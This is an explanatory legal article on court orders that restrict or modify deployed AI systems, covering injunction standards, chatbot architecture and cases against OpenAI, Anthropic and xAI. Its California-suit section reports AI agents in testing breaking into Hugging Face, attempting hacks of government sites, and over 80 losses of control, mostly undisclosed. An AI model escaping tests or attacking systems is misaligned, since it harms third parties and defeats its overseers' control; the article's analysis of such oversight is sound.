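# Court orders to restrict or modify deployed AI systems: what enforcement requires

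## What is a court-ordered restriction on an AI system?

A court-ordered restriction on an AI system is a judge's order to withdraw, limit or change a system that people are already using. In the United States, it is normally an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The court can punish disobedience, and both the disobedience and the power to punish it are called contempt. An injunction binds people and companies, including the firm that runs a chatbot, but not the chatbot itself, so compliance depends heavily on what the firm can make the chatbot do.

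US federal courts apply the same injunction rules to AI systems that they apply to factories or naval exercises.

### The orders a judge can make

The quickest is the temporary restraining order, a short emergency injunction that lasts until the court can hold a hearing. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*) lets a judge issue one without notifying the other side, but only if a sworn statement of specific facts clearly shows that irreparable injury will occur before that side can respond. Such an order expires after at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for the same length of time or the other side agrees to a longer extension.

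A preliminary injunction comes after notice to the defendant and usually lasts until the case ends. For both of these early orders, any claimant except the federal government must put up security, a sum to cover the defendant's losses if the restraint turns out to have been wrongful. The judge sets the amount, and for a chatbot with millions of paying users it could be more than an ordinary claimant can raise.

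A court issues a permanent injunction after the party seeking it wins the case. "Permanent" means that the injunction is part of the final judgment, and it may still have an end date. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid, for instance, is under a "permanent injunction" that bars it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

Rite Aid's order is also an agreed order, one that the parties negotiate and the judge signs. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts dangerous technology, describes it alongside an agreed order from December 2022. In that one, after five years of litigation, the data company hiQ accepted a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn and promised to destroy its data and source code. A judge who signs an agreed order doesn't have to decide whether the remedy is justified. The defendant has presumably promised only what it thinks it can do, but there is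 no basis for presuming this when a court imposes an order on an unwilling defendant.

Courts also distinguish between orders that forbid an act and orders that require one, called mandatory injunctions, which are harder to get. The leading example is *Garcia v. Google*, a 2015 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Week 9*. Cindy Lee Garcia had appeared for five seconds in an anti-Islamic film, received death threats, and asked for an order making Google take the film off YouTube. A three-judge panel ordered Google to do so within 24 hours, but the full court later dissolved that order. Because Garcia wanted Google "to remove (and to keep removing)" the film, whoever uploaded it, she was asking for a mandatory injunction and had to show that the law and the facts clearly favoured her, not merely that she would probably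 win.

Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, an order that a chatbot stop giving some kind of answer looks a lot like a mandatory order, even though it reads like a prohibition. The model will keep giving that kind of answer until an engineer intervenes, and somebody then has to monitor it as users find new ways to ask.

A single court order can both restrict how a company uses an AI system and require it to destroy data the system collected. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity, an AI search company, from using AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as browsers and accounts) to access Amazon's systems. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

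### What a claimant must prove

To get a preliminary injunction, a claimant must meet the four-part test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). In that case, environmental groups sued the Navy over sonar exercises off southern California that they said injured whales and dolphins.

The first is likely success on the merits, which means the claimant will probably win the case. The Ninth Circuit treats this as the most important factor and need not consider the others if it is missing. The injunction against Perplexity failed on this factor. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that the appeals court thought Amazon unlikely to succeed because the federal anti-hacking statute "contemplates access by a person". The court vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking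 Decision*, 2026). Stays during the appeal had kept it from taking effect, so nobody learned whether Perplexity could have complied.

The claimant must also be likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case is decided, meaning harm that a later payment cannot remedy. The lower courts in *Winter* had required only a "possibility" of such harm, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was too lenient. In AI cases, this requirement will often be hard to meet. Someone who gets a chatbot to give one dangerous answer has shown a capability, which is something the system can be made to do whether or not it normally does it. This doesn't show how often ordinary users get that answer, and the evidence for that is usually in the company's own logs.

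The balance of equities must also favor the claimant, so the judge compares the harm to the claimant without an order and the harm to the defendant with one. The trial judge in *Winter* first banned the sonar outright. When the appeals court found that too broad, she replaced the ban with six conditions. One required the Navy to shut the sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a ship. The Navy had already agreed to do so at 200 yards, and the Supreme Court calculated that the change made the shutdown area more than a hundred times larger. Each extra shutdown could set training back by days.

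Finally, the injunction must be in the public interest. In *Winter*, the Court thought this question was easy because of the threat from enemy submarines, and it struck down both conditions the Navy had challenged. It relied heavily on naval officers' predictions of how the conditions would affect training. Judges may have few people to ask besides a software company's engineers, but they don't owe those engineers the same deference.

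For a permanent injunction the claimant has already won, so likely success drops out. The test is in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court decision that WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in full. The claimant must show:

1. that it has suffered an irreparable injury;
2. that money and the other ordinary legal remedies cannot make up for it;
3. that an order is warranted once the judge has weighed the hardships on each side;
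4. that an injunction would not disserve the public interest.

After a jury found that eBay had infringed MercExchange's patent, the trial court refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents. The appeals court reversed, applying a general rule that courts should enjoin infringers. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches. Proving that a right was infringed does not automatically entitle its owner to an injunction, and the Court noted that it had repeatedly rejected automatic injunctions in copyright cases too. Four justices added that damages may well be enough when the invention is a small component of a larger product and the claimant mainly wants leverage in negotiations. An AI company could make a similar argument against a claimant whose work was a very small part of the training data.

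### Courts and agencies

A court waits for somebody to sue, while many agencies can issue an order first and defend it later. Perez cites the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX as the purest example. The Federal Aviation Administration issued its order on March 13, 2019, within days of the second crash and before anyone had established the cause. The order took effect immediately, though aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. California's motor vehicle department used a similar power in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

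Court review comes afterwards and may not achieve much. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, a judge enjoined the government's six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. The Interior Department withdrew it and issued a second one with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because the injunction covered only the first moratorium. Still, agencies have less room than they had. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how the Supreme Court has since 2024 ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes and moved some penalty cases into the courts. By Perez's count, no American statute written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system, so an agency has to use a power written for another field.

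Courts and agencies do not often stop AI systems. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and resolved their disagreements using rules set in advance. The system was interrupted in 241 of the incidents. Agencies and executives were responsible for 58 of these interruptions, courts for 41, and companies withdrawing their own systems for 76. The database includes only reported incidents, so these figures give only a rough idea of the proportions.

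### Inside a deployed chatbot

A chatbot subject to a court order is made up of several parts, which different firms may control. The provider is the firm that develops a model and supplies it to others, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use.

When a customer types a question to a furniture shop's customer-service bot, the shop's program adds standing instructions ("you are a helpful assistant for a furniture shop, do not discuss competitors") and sends the whole text to the provider's servers. A safeguard classifier, a separate program that screens requests or outputs and blocks some of them, may check the text there. The server then runs the text through the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model, to produce a reply, which a second classifier may check. Sometimes the reply is a request to use a tool, for example to issue a refund. The model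 cannot do that itself. As Perez points out, a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and the program holding the account carries it out. Cancelling the program's credentials (its passwords and digital keys) therefore stops the refunds, whatever the model writes.

| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it in a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text of a request into a reply | Provider |
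| Instructions | Set the bot's role and limits for every conversation | Deployer, within the provider's rules |
| Safeguard classifiers | Screen requests and replies | Provider; some deployers add their own |
| Tools | Search, run code, send messages, make payments | Deployer, and the outside services behind the tools |
| Accounts | Identify users and give tools their access | Deployer or provider for logins; outside services for the rest |
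| Servers | Run everything | Provider, or a cloud company that rents it the machines |

A model's weights do nothing on their own. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) calls a model "an inert artifact" until somebody builds it into a service. The same weights can also be used in very different products. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure firms, had some of those safeguards lifted.

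All this describes a hosted model, which stays on machines that the provider runs or rents. Users send text and get text back, and the provider can change the model, block a user or shut the service down. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them. Whoever does so writes the instructions, decides whether to use classifiers, and can train the weights further. The original provider may not know the copy exists.

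Under Rule 65, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees, lawyers and others acting for them, and anyone else in "active concert or participation" with them, provided they have actual notice of it. Controlling part of the system does not by itself put a company in any of these groups. A claimant who sues only the shop has therefore not automatically bound the provider, even though the provider holds the weights and most of the classifiers.

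### Four things an order can demand

An order can require complete withdrawal of the system, as a Brazilian court did in 2022 for facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Withdrawing a hosted chatbot is technically the simplest demand to meet, since the provider can stop serving it, but it also takes the most away from people who were using the system harmlessly.

An order can prohibit one function and let the rest keep running. Rite Aid's shops, for example, stayed open without face recognition. Disabling a chatbot's function is easy if it is a separate tool, such as web browsing or payments, and much harder if it is encoded in the model's weights, such as the ability to write in the style of a particular novelist.

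A court-ordered restriction can also change how the system behaves. In 2020 an Italian court found that Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking its riders discriminated unlawfully and had to change. In the United States, the car-safety regulator's 2023 recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature took the form of a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and all the cars stayed on the road. To change a chatbot's behavior, engineers would have to modify its instructions, classifiers or weights, and none of these gives certain control over its output.

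A restriction can also exclude some users, but this works only if the company can identify them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic trained a classifier against the bypass that had prompted the directive.

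### Authority and capacity

The Commerce Department claimed the legal authority to order the exclusion of one group of users, but Anthropic lacked the technical capacity to exclude them. Either can exist without the other, and Perez tried to measure which is more often missing. In 632 of the incidents he examined, nobody stopped the system although a stop was conceivable. He judged that legal authority was missing in 506 of them and technical capacity in the other 126.

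On those figures, it is less common for a judge to have the power to act but lack the technology to carry out the order. But the split is uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, his two models gave the same answer only about 60 percent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible, and his rules counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention. For autonomous systems the result reverses, with technology missing in 30 of 35 cases. Among the cases of physical harm where technology was the gap, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice.

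Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a free advice chatbot on another company's hosted model. A thirteen-year-old follows its dosing advice and ends up in hospital. The parents sue the chain and win. The judge does not want to take the service away from adults who rely on it, so she gives the chain until Monday to stop the chatbot from giving dosing advice to anyone under sixteen, while leaving it otherwise unchanged. She has the authority, and the chain is willing. The chain adds a line to the instructions, which the model mostly follows. But the chain does not know how old its users are, because nobody signs in, and a reliable age check would take months to build. The model's provider could block dosing questions with a classifier, but that would block them for adults too. The cloud company can only switch off the servers. If the chain misses the deadline, Rule 70 lets the judge appoint someone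 else to do the work at the chain's expense, but nobody she could appoint could have met the deadline either.

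## What have courts been asked to order, and what have they ordered?

In 2026, claimants brought several cases against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and they have asked for far more than judges have ordered. One judge ordered OpenAI to drop a product name, and another ordered it to keep one man's account locked. Florida has asked a court to halt the development of new models, and California has asked one to change how OpenAI develops and tests them. Neither state appears to have a ruling yet.

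OpenAI used the name "cameo" for a feature of its video generator, Sora. A company called Cameo, which sells personalized videos, sued over the trademark. In February 2026, Judge Eumi Lee barred OpenAI from using the name, or anything confusingly similar, within Sora while the case proceeds, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). To comply, OpenAI had to change some text, but Sora could keep making the same videos. Anyone who opened Sora could check whether the name had been removed.

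### One man's account

On April 9, 2026, a woman using the pseudonym Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco. She said her ex-boyfriend had stalked her for months with ChatGPT's help, using it to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her that he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Police had arrested him in January on four felony counts. A court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, then ordered his release on April 8 because the state had taken too long to move him there from jail.

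Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), which her lawyers filed the day after the suit, asked the judge to make OpenAI do five things:

1. deny the man access to his ChatGPT account and every other OpenAI product;
2. ensure that he had not created new accounts;
3. tell Doe if he tried to get back in;
4. warn other potential victims identified in his chats, and the police, if OpenAI had reason to believe he was a threat;
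5. preserve his complete chat logs and give them to Doe.

Her lawyers wrote that OpenAI could do all of this without cost. That is plausible for blocking a known account, which only takes a change to a login record. But to ensure that the man has no other account, OpenAI has to recognize him when he uses a new email address, and it can't guarantee that it always will.

To issue the warnings, someone would have to read and judge his conversations, and those judgments are easy to get wrong. Doe's lawyers cited a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign that he was planning violence. The law professor Eugene Volokh read the exhibits and thought the title probably referred to the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnea can suffocate a fetus, though Volokh called this guesswork.

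Before the hearing, OpenAI agreed to suspend the account and take some steps against new ones, but it did not agree to give warnings or hand over the logs. Doe's lawyers had reason to distrust a voluntary suspension. In August 2025, OpenAI had deactivated the man's account after its safety systems flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. It upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed the decision the next day and apologized to him for the inconvenience. When Doe reported him in November, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.

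California judges decide such requests by weighing two factors, the claimant's chance of winning at trial and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, instead of applying the four-part *Winter* test. A strong showing on one factor makes up for a weaker showing on the other. A suspension was easy to justify under this approach because OpenAI had already begun one and lost almost nothing by continuing it.

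On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered that the accounts "will remain suspended" until a hearing on May 6. The order went no further, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026). OpenAI would now risk contempt if it restored the account, as it had in August, but the order didn't test whether the company could do anything it wasn't already doing. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that the court was to decide on a longer injunction at the May hearing. It is unclear what the court decided.

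OpenAI's lawyers objected on the user's behalf, arguing that blocking him from ChatGPT for every purpose would be far too broad. They cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 Supreme Court decision about barring people from internet platforms. Volokh shares the concern. He writes that OpenAI may choose to drop a customer, but a court order to do so raises a free-speech question, and this man wasn't a party to the case and had no chance to speak. He allows that such an order might be justifiable where a court has found that someone committed a crime and is seriously unwell.

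A narrower order would have been much harder to carry out. If the judge had let the man use ChatGPT for anything except writing about Doe, OpenAI would have had to catch every reference to her, including nicknames and coded text. Doe's lawyers say he had already used ChatGPT to put a death threat into Base64, a format that turns readable text into a string of letters and digits. An account ban avoids that problem because it blocks everything he might use ChatGPT for, including harmless things like recipes and tax help.

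### Florida's request to halt development

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in the circuit court for Highlands County. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state accuses them of misleading Floridians about how safe ChatGPT is. It asks the court to stop those practices "in the State of Florida" and to end what it calls a public nuisance. The suit has ten counts and seeks damages, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

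The two sides then spent the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. OpenAI wanted a federal court, but Florida had brought claims only under state law and called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous", as Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). In mid-September, Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) that a federal judge had sent the case back to the state court.

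On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards, or misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is. Minors in Florida could no longer use ChatGPT. The state also objects to the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and wants it to stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. As of early December, there was no sign of a ruling.

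OpenAI can obey an order about its advertising claims by instructing the staff who write them. To keep out minors in Florida, it has to determine users' ages and locations, and every way of estimating age gets some people wrong. Demands about how ChatGPT talks are even harder to define. OpenAI could instruct ChatGPT never to write "I", but a user who asks for a cover letter needs one in the first person. A follow-up question at the end of a reply may keep a lonely teenager talking, but it may also be one a good doctor would ask.

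Halting development is technically simple by comparison, because OpenAI can stop its training runs, but it is also the demand that reaches furthest. The June complaint concerned practices in Florida, but OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and if it doesn't develop a model, nobody in any state can use it. The severity of the halt would depend on the exception for independent guardrails. It would be a short delay if outside firms could supply adequate ones in a month, but it might never end if nobody could say what counted as adequate.

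Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to Walker and Lotz in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (2026). If he is right, ordering the company to control how its systems behave would achieve little, and the only order it could be certain to obey is one to stop building them.

The state's motion also argues that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed" the request. Earlier in September, as Perez recounts, Altman had backed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for outside evaluators inside the leading labs and coordinated checkpoints on what new models can do. But the order Florida seeks would bind only OpenAI, and Altman can support a slowdown that his competitors share while opposing one that doesn't apply to them.

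As evidence, Florida cites incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and attempted hacks of US government websites. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, after Florida sued. OpenAI can object that hacking by experimental agents has little to do with a complaint about marketing and chatbot advice, and even less with whether a sixteen-year-old may use ChatGPT for homework.

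### California's suit over testing

California's suit is about the Hugging Face attack itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, under the state's unfair-competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on the way OpenAI tests its models. It alleges that the company puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments.

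Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants binding orders to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance, $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. The phrase "abate the nuisance" describes a result but doesn't specify what an engineer would have to change.

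OpenAI says it is setting up more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. A judge could make those measures compulsory, much as Judge Kahn did with the account suspension. OpenAI will presumably argue that such an order is unnecessary. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major lab has identified, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

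An injunction here would cover research that the public can't see. A user who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot has the conversation, but outsiders may never hear about an agent that escapes from a test. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI has told investigators about more than 80 losses of control over agents in its tests but had made only 27 public. If so, a court relying on public reports would have missed about two-thirds of them.

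### How often courts stop AI systems

A handful of cases against one company can't show how often courts stop AI systems. Perez's incident study draws on a much larger set, the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms and near-harms. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez set aside 80 that he had used to develop his method, coded the other 1,400, and dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The true share may be lower, since a stop that prevents harm is less likely to produce a report.

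Only about one in six stops came from a court order. In 28 of the 41 cases, the court relied on public law (here, administrative, constitutional, criminal or human-rights law). The other 13 involved private claims such as tort and contract. Jane Doe's negligence suit is a private claim, the less common type.

Courts have issued orders to stop under both public law, as in the São Paulo metro case, and private law, as in the Deliveroo case. Both cases concerned narrow systems. A metro can switch off face recognition and keep the trains running, and a delivery company can rewrite the rule that ranks its riders, then compare the new rankings with the old. OpenAI can't change ChatGPT's answers by rewriting a rule in this way, because nobody wrote a rule that produces them.

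Some of the 41 court-ordered stops are stops only in a loose sense. Perez includes a 2019 Australian case in which a court set aside a debt raised by "robodebt", the government's automated system for recovering welfare payments, though by his own account the government had already stopped raising debts that way. Yet he excludes a 2016 case in which a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley mall and the mall docked its robots within days, because the harm was already complete. He would have counted fewer than 41 court-ordered stops if he had been as strict with the court cases.

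### Missing authority or missing technology

Perez also asked whether somebody could have stopped each system, and he found no incident in which this was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, the means were available and nobody used them. He split the other 632 into 506 legal gaps and 126 technical ones.

His category of missing authority includes at least one case in which a court could have acted. His main example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and that American courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a challenge to COMPAS and let judges keep using it, with cautionary limits. Perez counts COMPAS as a legal gap because no institution existed to review, suspend or withdraw it, but the Wisconsin court could have ruled against its use. If many of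 the 506 cases are like this one, the figure understates the power that courts had and chose not to use.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. They followed the same written instructions, and neither saw the other's answers. They agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91 percent of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80 percent, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 percent. Perez personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm.

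Two coders will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The three scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. For feasibility, the models agreed on 60 percent of incidents, and the kappa of 0.32 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 41 percent.

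Perez notes that kappa can be low despite high agreement when most cases have the same answer. That is a fair defense of the score on what stopped the system, because the answer is "nothing" in 80 percent of incidents. It is a weaker defense of the score on feasibility, where the largest category holds only about half of the incidents. The split between 506 and 126 has even less support, because Perez recorded it only after settling the disagreements, so there is no figure for how often the models agreed on it. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly hard ones, and changed his coding of five.

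Perez counts deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which tilts his results toward legal rather than technical gaps. His reason was that victims mainly lacked an enforceable legal duty and a remedy that worked across borders. But he also records in his coding scheme that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance, and he concedes that a reader who gives this more weight would count many of the cases as technical.

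Moving 191 cases would put technology ahead. That is a lot, but informational harms, where much of this content falls, account for 236 of the legal gaps. Perez reports that his findings hold when he uses only the incidents on which both models agreed, but this doesn't settle the matter because both models followed the same rule about deepfakes.

The split also varies greatly with the kind of harm and the kind of system. Each half of this table covers all 632 cases:

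| | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| **By harm** | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **By system** | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

Many of these technical gaps concern stopping a machine in the moment, so the last row doesn't prove that courts can't stop agents. One of Perez's examples is a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a white trailer in 2016 because its cameras could not tell the trailer from a bright sky. No technology then available would have stopped the car in time. A judge could still have ordered Tesla to disable Autopilot the next day, and Tesla could have complied.

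The row also contains very little about the kind of agent in the Florida and California suits. Of the 30 agentic cases where technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. All of them predate the attack on Hugging Face.

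## How exactly must an order describe what the system may no longer do?

A federal injunction must specify which conduct would violate it. Rule 65(d) requires the judge to give reasons, state the terms specifically, and describe "in reasonable detail" what the defendant must do or stop doing. The description has to be in the order itself, so the judge can't just refer to the complaint. A federal judge would violate the rule by ordering a company only to "abate the nuisance." California sued OpenAI in a state court, where the federal rule doesn't apply.

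Higher courts reject orders that are too vague. In *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974), the US Supreme Court found that a lower court's judgment, entered merely "in accordance with the Opinion", was wholly inadequate. More recently, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, rejected an order telling a university to "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling and golf teams during a lawsuit. The university could have kept all three teams but halved their budgets, and it would have been unclear whether that was contempt.

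An order restricting a chatbot is harder to make specific, because nobody at the company chooses each reply. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer and then a bad one a few minutes later.

Lee and colleagues divide the production of an AI output into stages, including compiling the training data, training the model, deploying it as a service and generating a reply. A judge can aim an order at any of them. The company directly controls what goes into training and which filters run, so a judge can describe those acts fairly exactly. The company only influences the replies, but they are usually what the claimant complains about.

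### The song lyrics case

Eight music publishers, including Concord and several Universal companies, sued Anthropic in October 2023 for using song lyrics to train its chatbot, Claude. A month later, they asked for a preliminary injunction. The case moved from Tennessee to California, where Judge Eumi Lee ruled on the injunction on March 25, 2025, sixteen months after the publishers first asked for it.

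The publishers wanted Anthropic to keep its existing filters on Claude's replies, and the two sides resolved that part by agreement. The publishers also wanted the company to stop "using copies of lyrics (or portions of lyrics)" from songs they owned or controlled to train future models, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*. That restriction would not have required Anthropic to retrain its existing models or take them off the market.

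Lee refused to grant the injunction. The publishers had attached a list of 500 songs to their complaint, but their request would have covered hundreds of thousands of works, including any they acquired later, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). They could not tell her how many songs that was, and they offered no "concrete or definitive way" for Anthropic to find out. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers’ Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit (1)* (2025) reports that she called the request "elusive and poorly defined". She was also unwilling to protect songs that the publishers might not own, as Sookman (2025) explains.

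Anthropic had argued that keeping such an undefined library out of its training data would be "virtually impossible", according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies (Updated)*. An engineer who found eight lines of verse on a web page in the training data would have to work out that they are lyrics, which song they come from, and who currently owns it, since publishers buy and sell catalogs. "Portions of lyrics" also has no minimum length, so even a phrase as common in songs as "I love you" would count.

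The unclear wording created a technical problem as well as a legal one, because Anthropic couldn't have built a filter for songs that nobody had listed. Farella Braun + Martel concludes that the obstacle was legal clarity and not technical feasibility, which is right in the sense that Lee didn't call the task technically impossible. If the publishers had supplied a list with the full text of each song, engineers would have known what to look for and could have searched the training data for matches and removed them. They would still have missed some translations and misheard versions, and removed some reviews that quote a chorus.

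Even with a list, the publishers would not have won the injunction, because Lee also found no irreparable harm. Most of the reputational damage they described came from what Claude wrote, which the settlement already covered. They couldn't identify any licensing deal they had lost. Lee also reasoned that if other AI developers were paying to train on copyrighted material, any harm to the licensing market "would be compensable", as quoted by Music Business Worldwide. The ruling therefore doesn't show that a well-drafted ban on training data would succeed.

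The publishers have asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs. She had heard argument but not ruled when PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) appeared on October 24, 2026. At a hearing around the same time, she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of Claude's outputs were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. If she orders Anthropic to stop producing some kind of output, she will need those categories to describe what the order prohibits.

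### The agreement on Claude's replies

On January 2, 2025, Lee signed the settlement on filters between the publishers and Anthropic, *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025). It calls the filters "Guardrails" and describes them only as measures by which Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs". Anthropic must keep them on its current models and apply guardrails to new models and products in a consistent way. It may change them as long as the changes do not "materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails".

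The agreement also sets up a complaints procedure, which lasts as long as the case does:

1. The publishers notify Anthropic in writing that the guardrails aren't effectively preventing Claude from reproducing their lyrics or writing new works based on them.
2. Anthropic responds "expeditiously" and investigates, with the publishers' cooperation.
3. Anthropic sends a detailed written answer that either explains when and how it will address the problem or clearly states that it won't.
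4. If the publishers are unhappy, they can ask the court to step in quickly. They don't have to wait for the procedure to finish.

Anthropic promised to explain itself when the guardrails fail, but not to fix every failure or to guarantee that Claude would never print a lyric. The agreement's term "expeditiously" could mean a week or two months. The largest gap concerns the word "efficacy", because the agreement contains no figure for how well the guardrails worked in January 2025. The publishers would need that figure to check whether the guardrails had become worse.

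If Lee had imposed this wording against Anthropic's will, Anthropic could have objected that the order didn't describe the guardrails the company had to keep. But Anthropic knows its own guardrails, so the vagueness here mostly hurts the publishers, who have to enforce a promise about guardrails they can't see.

The agreement did let Lee hold Anthropic to the guardrails it had when it signed, without resolving a dispute about its earlier ones. Anthropic told the court that it had always had guardrails and that any failures were a "bug". The publishers say the company added copyright guardrails only after they sued.

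Guardrails can also create evidence against the company that uses them. In October 2025, Judge Lee let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic is responsible when users get Claude to produce lyrics (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic must face music publishers’ copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*). The publishers argued in part that the guardrails had alerted Anthropic to what users were doing. Because claimants can use logs of the attempts a company's filters catch against it, the company has a reason to log less. A judge who wants good records should therefore order the company to keep them.

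### One false statement, or one kind of image

An order is much easier to draft when the claimant objects to one sentence. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X through the account @grok. It falsely wrote there that Campact, a German campaign group, received government money. On September 23, 2025, a regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction that forbids xAI to spread this statement through @grok, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Grok answered correctly in a later test.

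xAI knows exactly which claim it has to prevent, and Campact can recognize a violation when it sees one. But even one false claim has many wordings. Grok could write that taxpayers fund Campact, or that Berlin pays its bills, or simply include it in a list of state-funded groups. German courts deal with this by reading such orders to cover statements with the same core meaning. That closes an obvious loophole, though it leaves xAI's engineers to judge how far the core extends. And one correct answer in a test is weak evidence about a system whose answers vary.

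A clinic's chatbot described the two doctors behind the business as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, aesthetic "medicine" and aesthetic "treatments", three titles they didn't hold, according to CMS's *Germany* (2026). A consumer association sued to stop the false claims, and the case may still go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. An order that banned only the first title would not have covered the other two.

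In its order against Grok, the Amsterdam District Court (2026) had to describe a whole category of content. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, had sued over nude images that people were making with Grok's image editor. On March 26, 2026, the court barred Grok from generating or distributing non-consensual nude images and child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands (PPC Land, 2026). People mostly agree on what a nude image is, but consent is harder to determine because a photograph doesn't show whether the woman in it has agreed.

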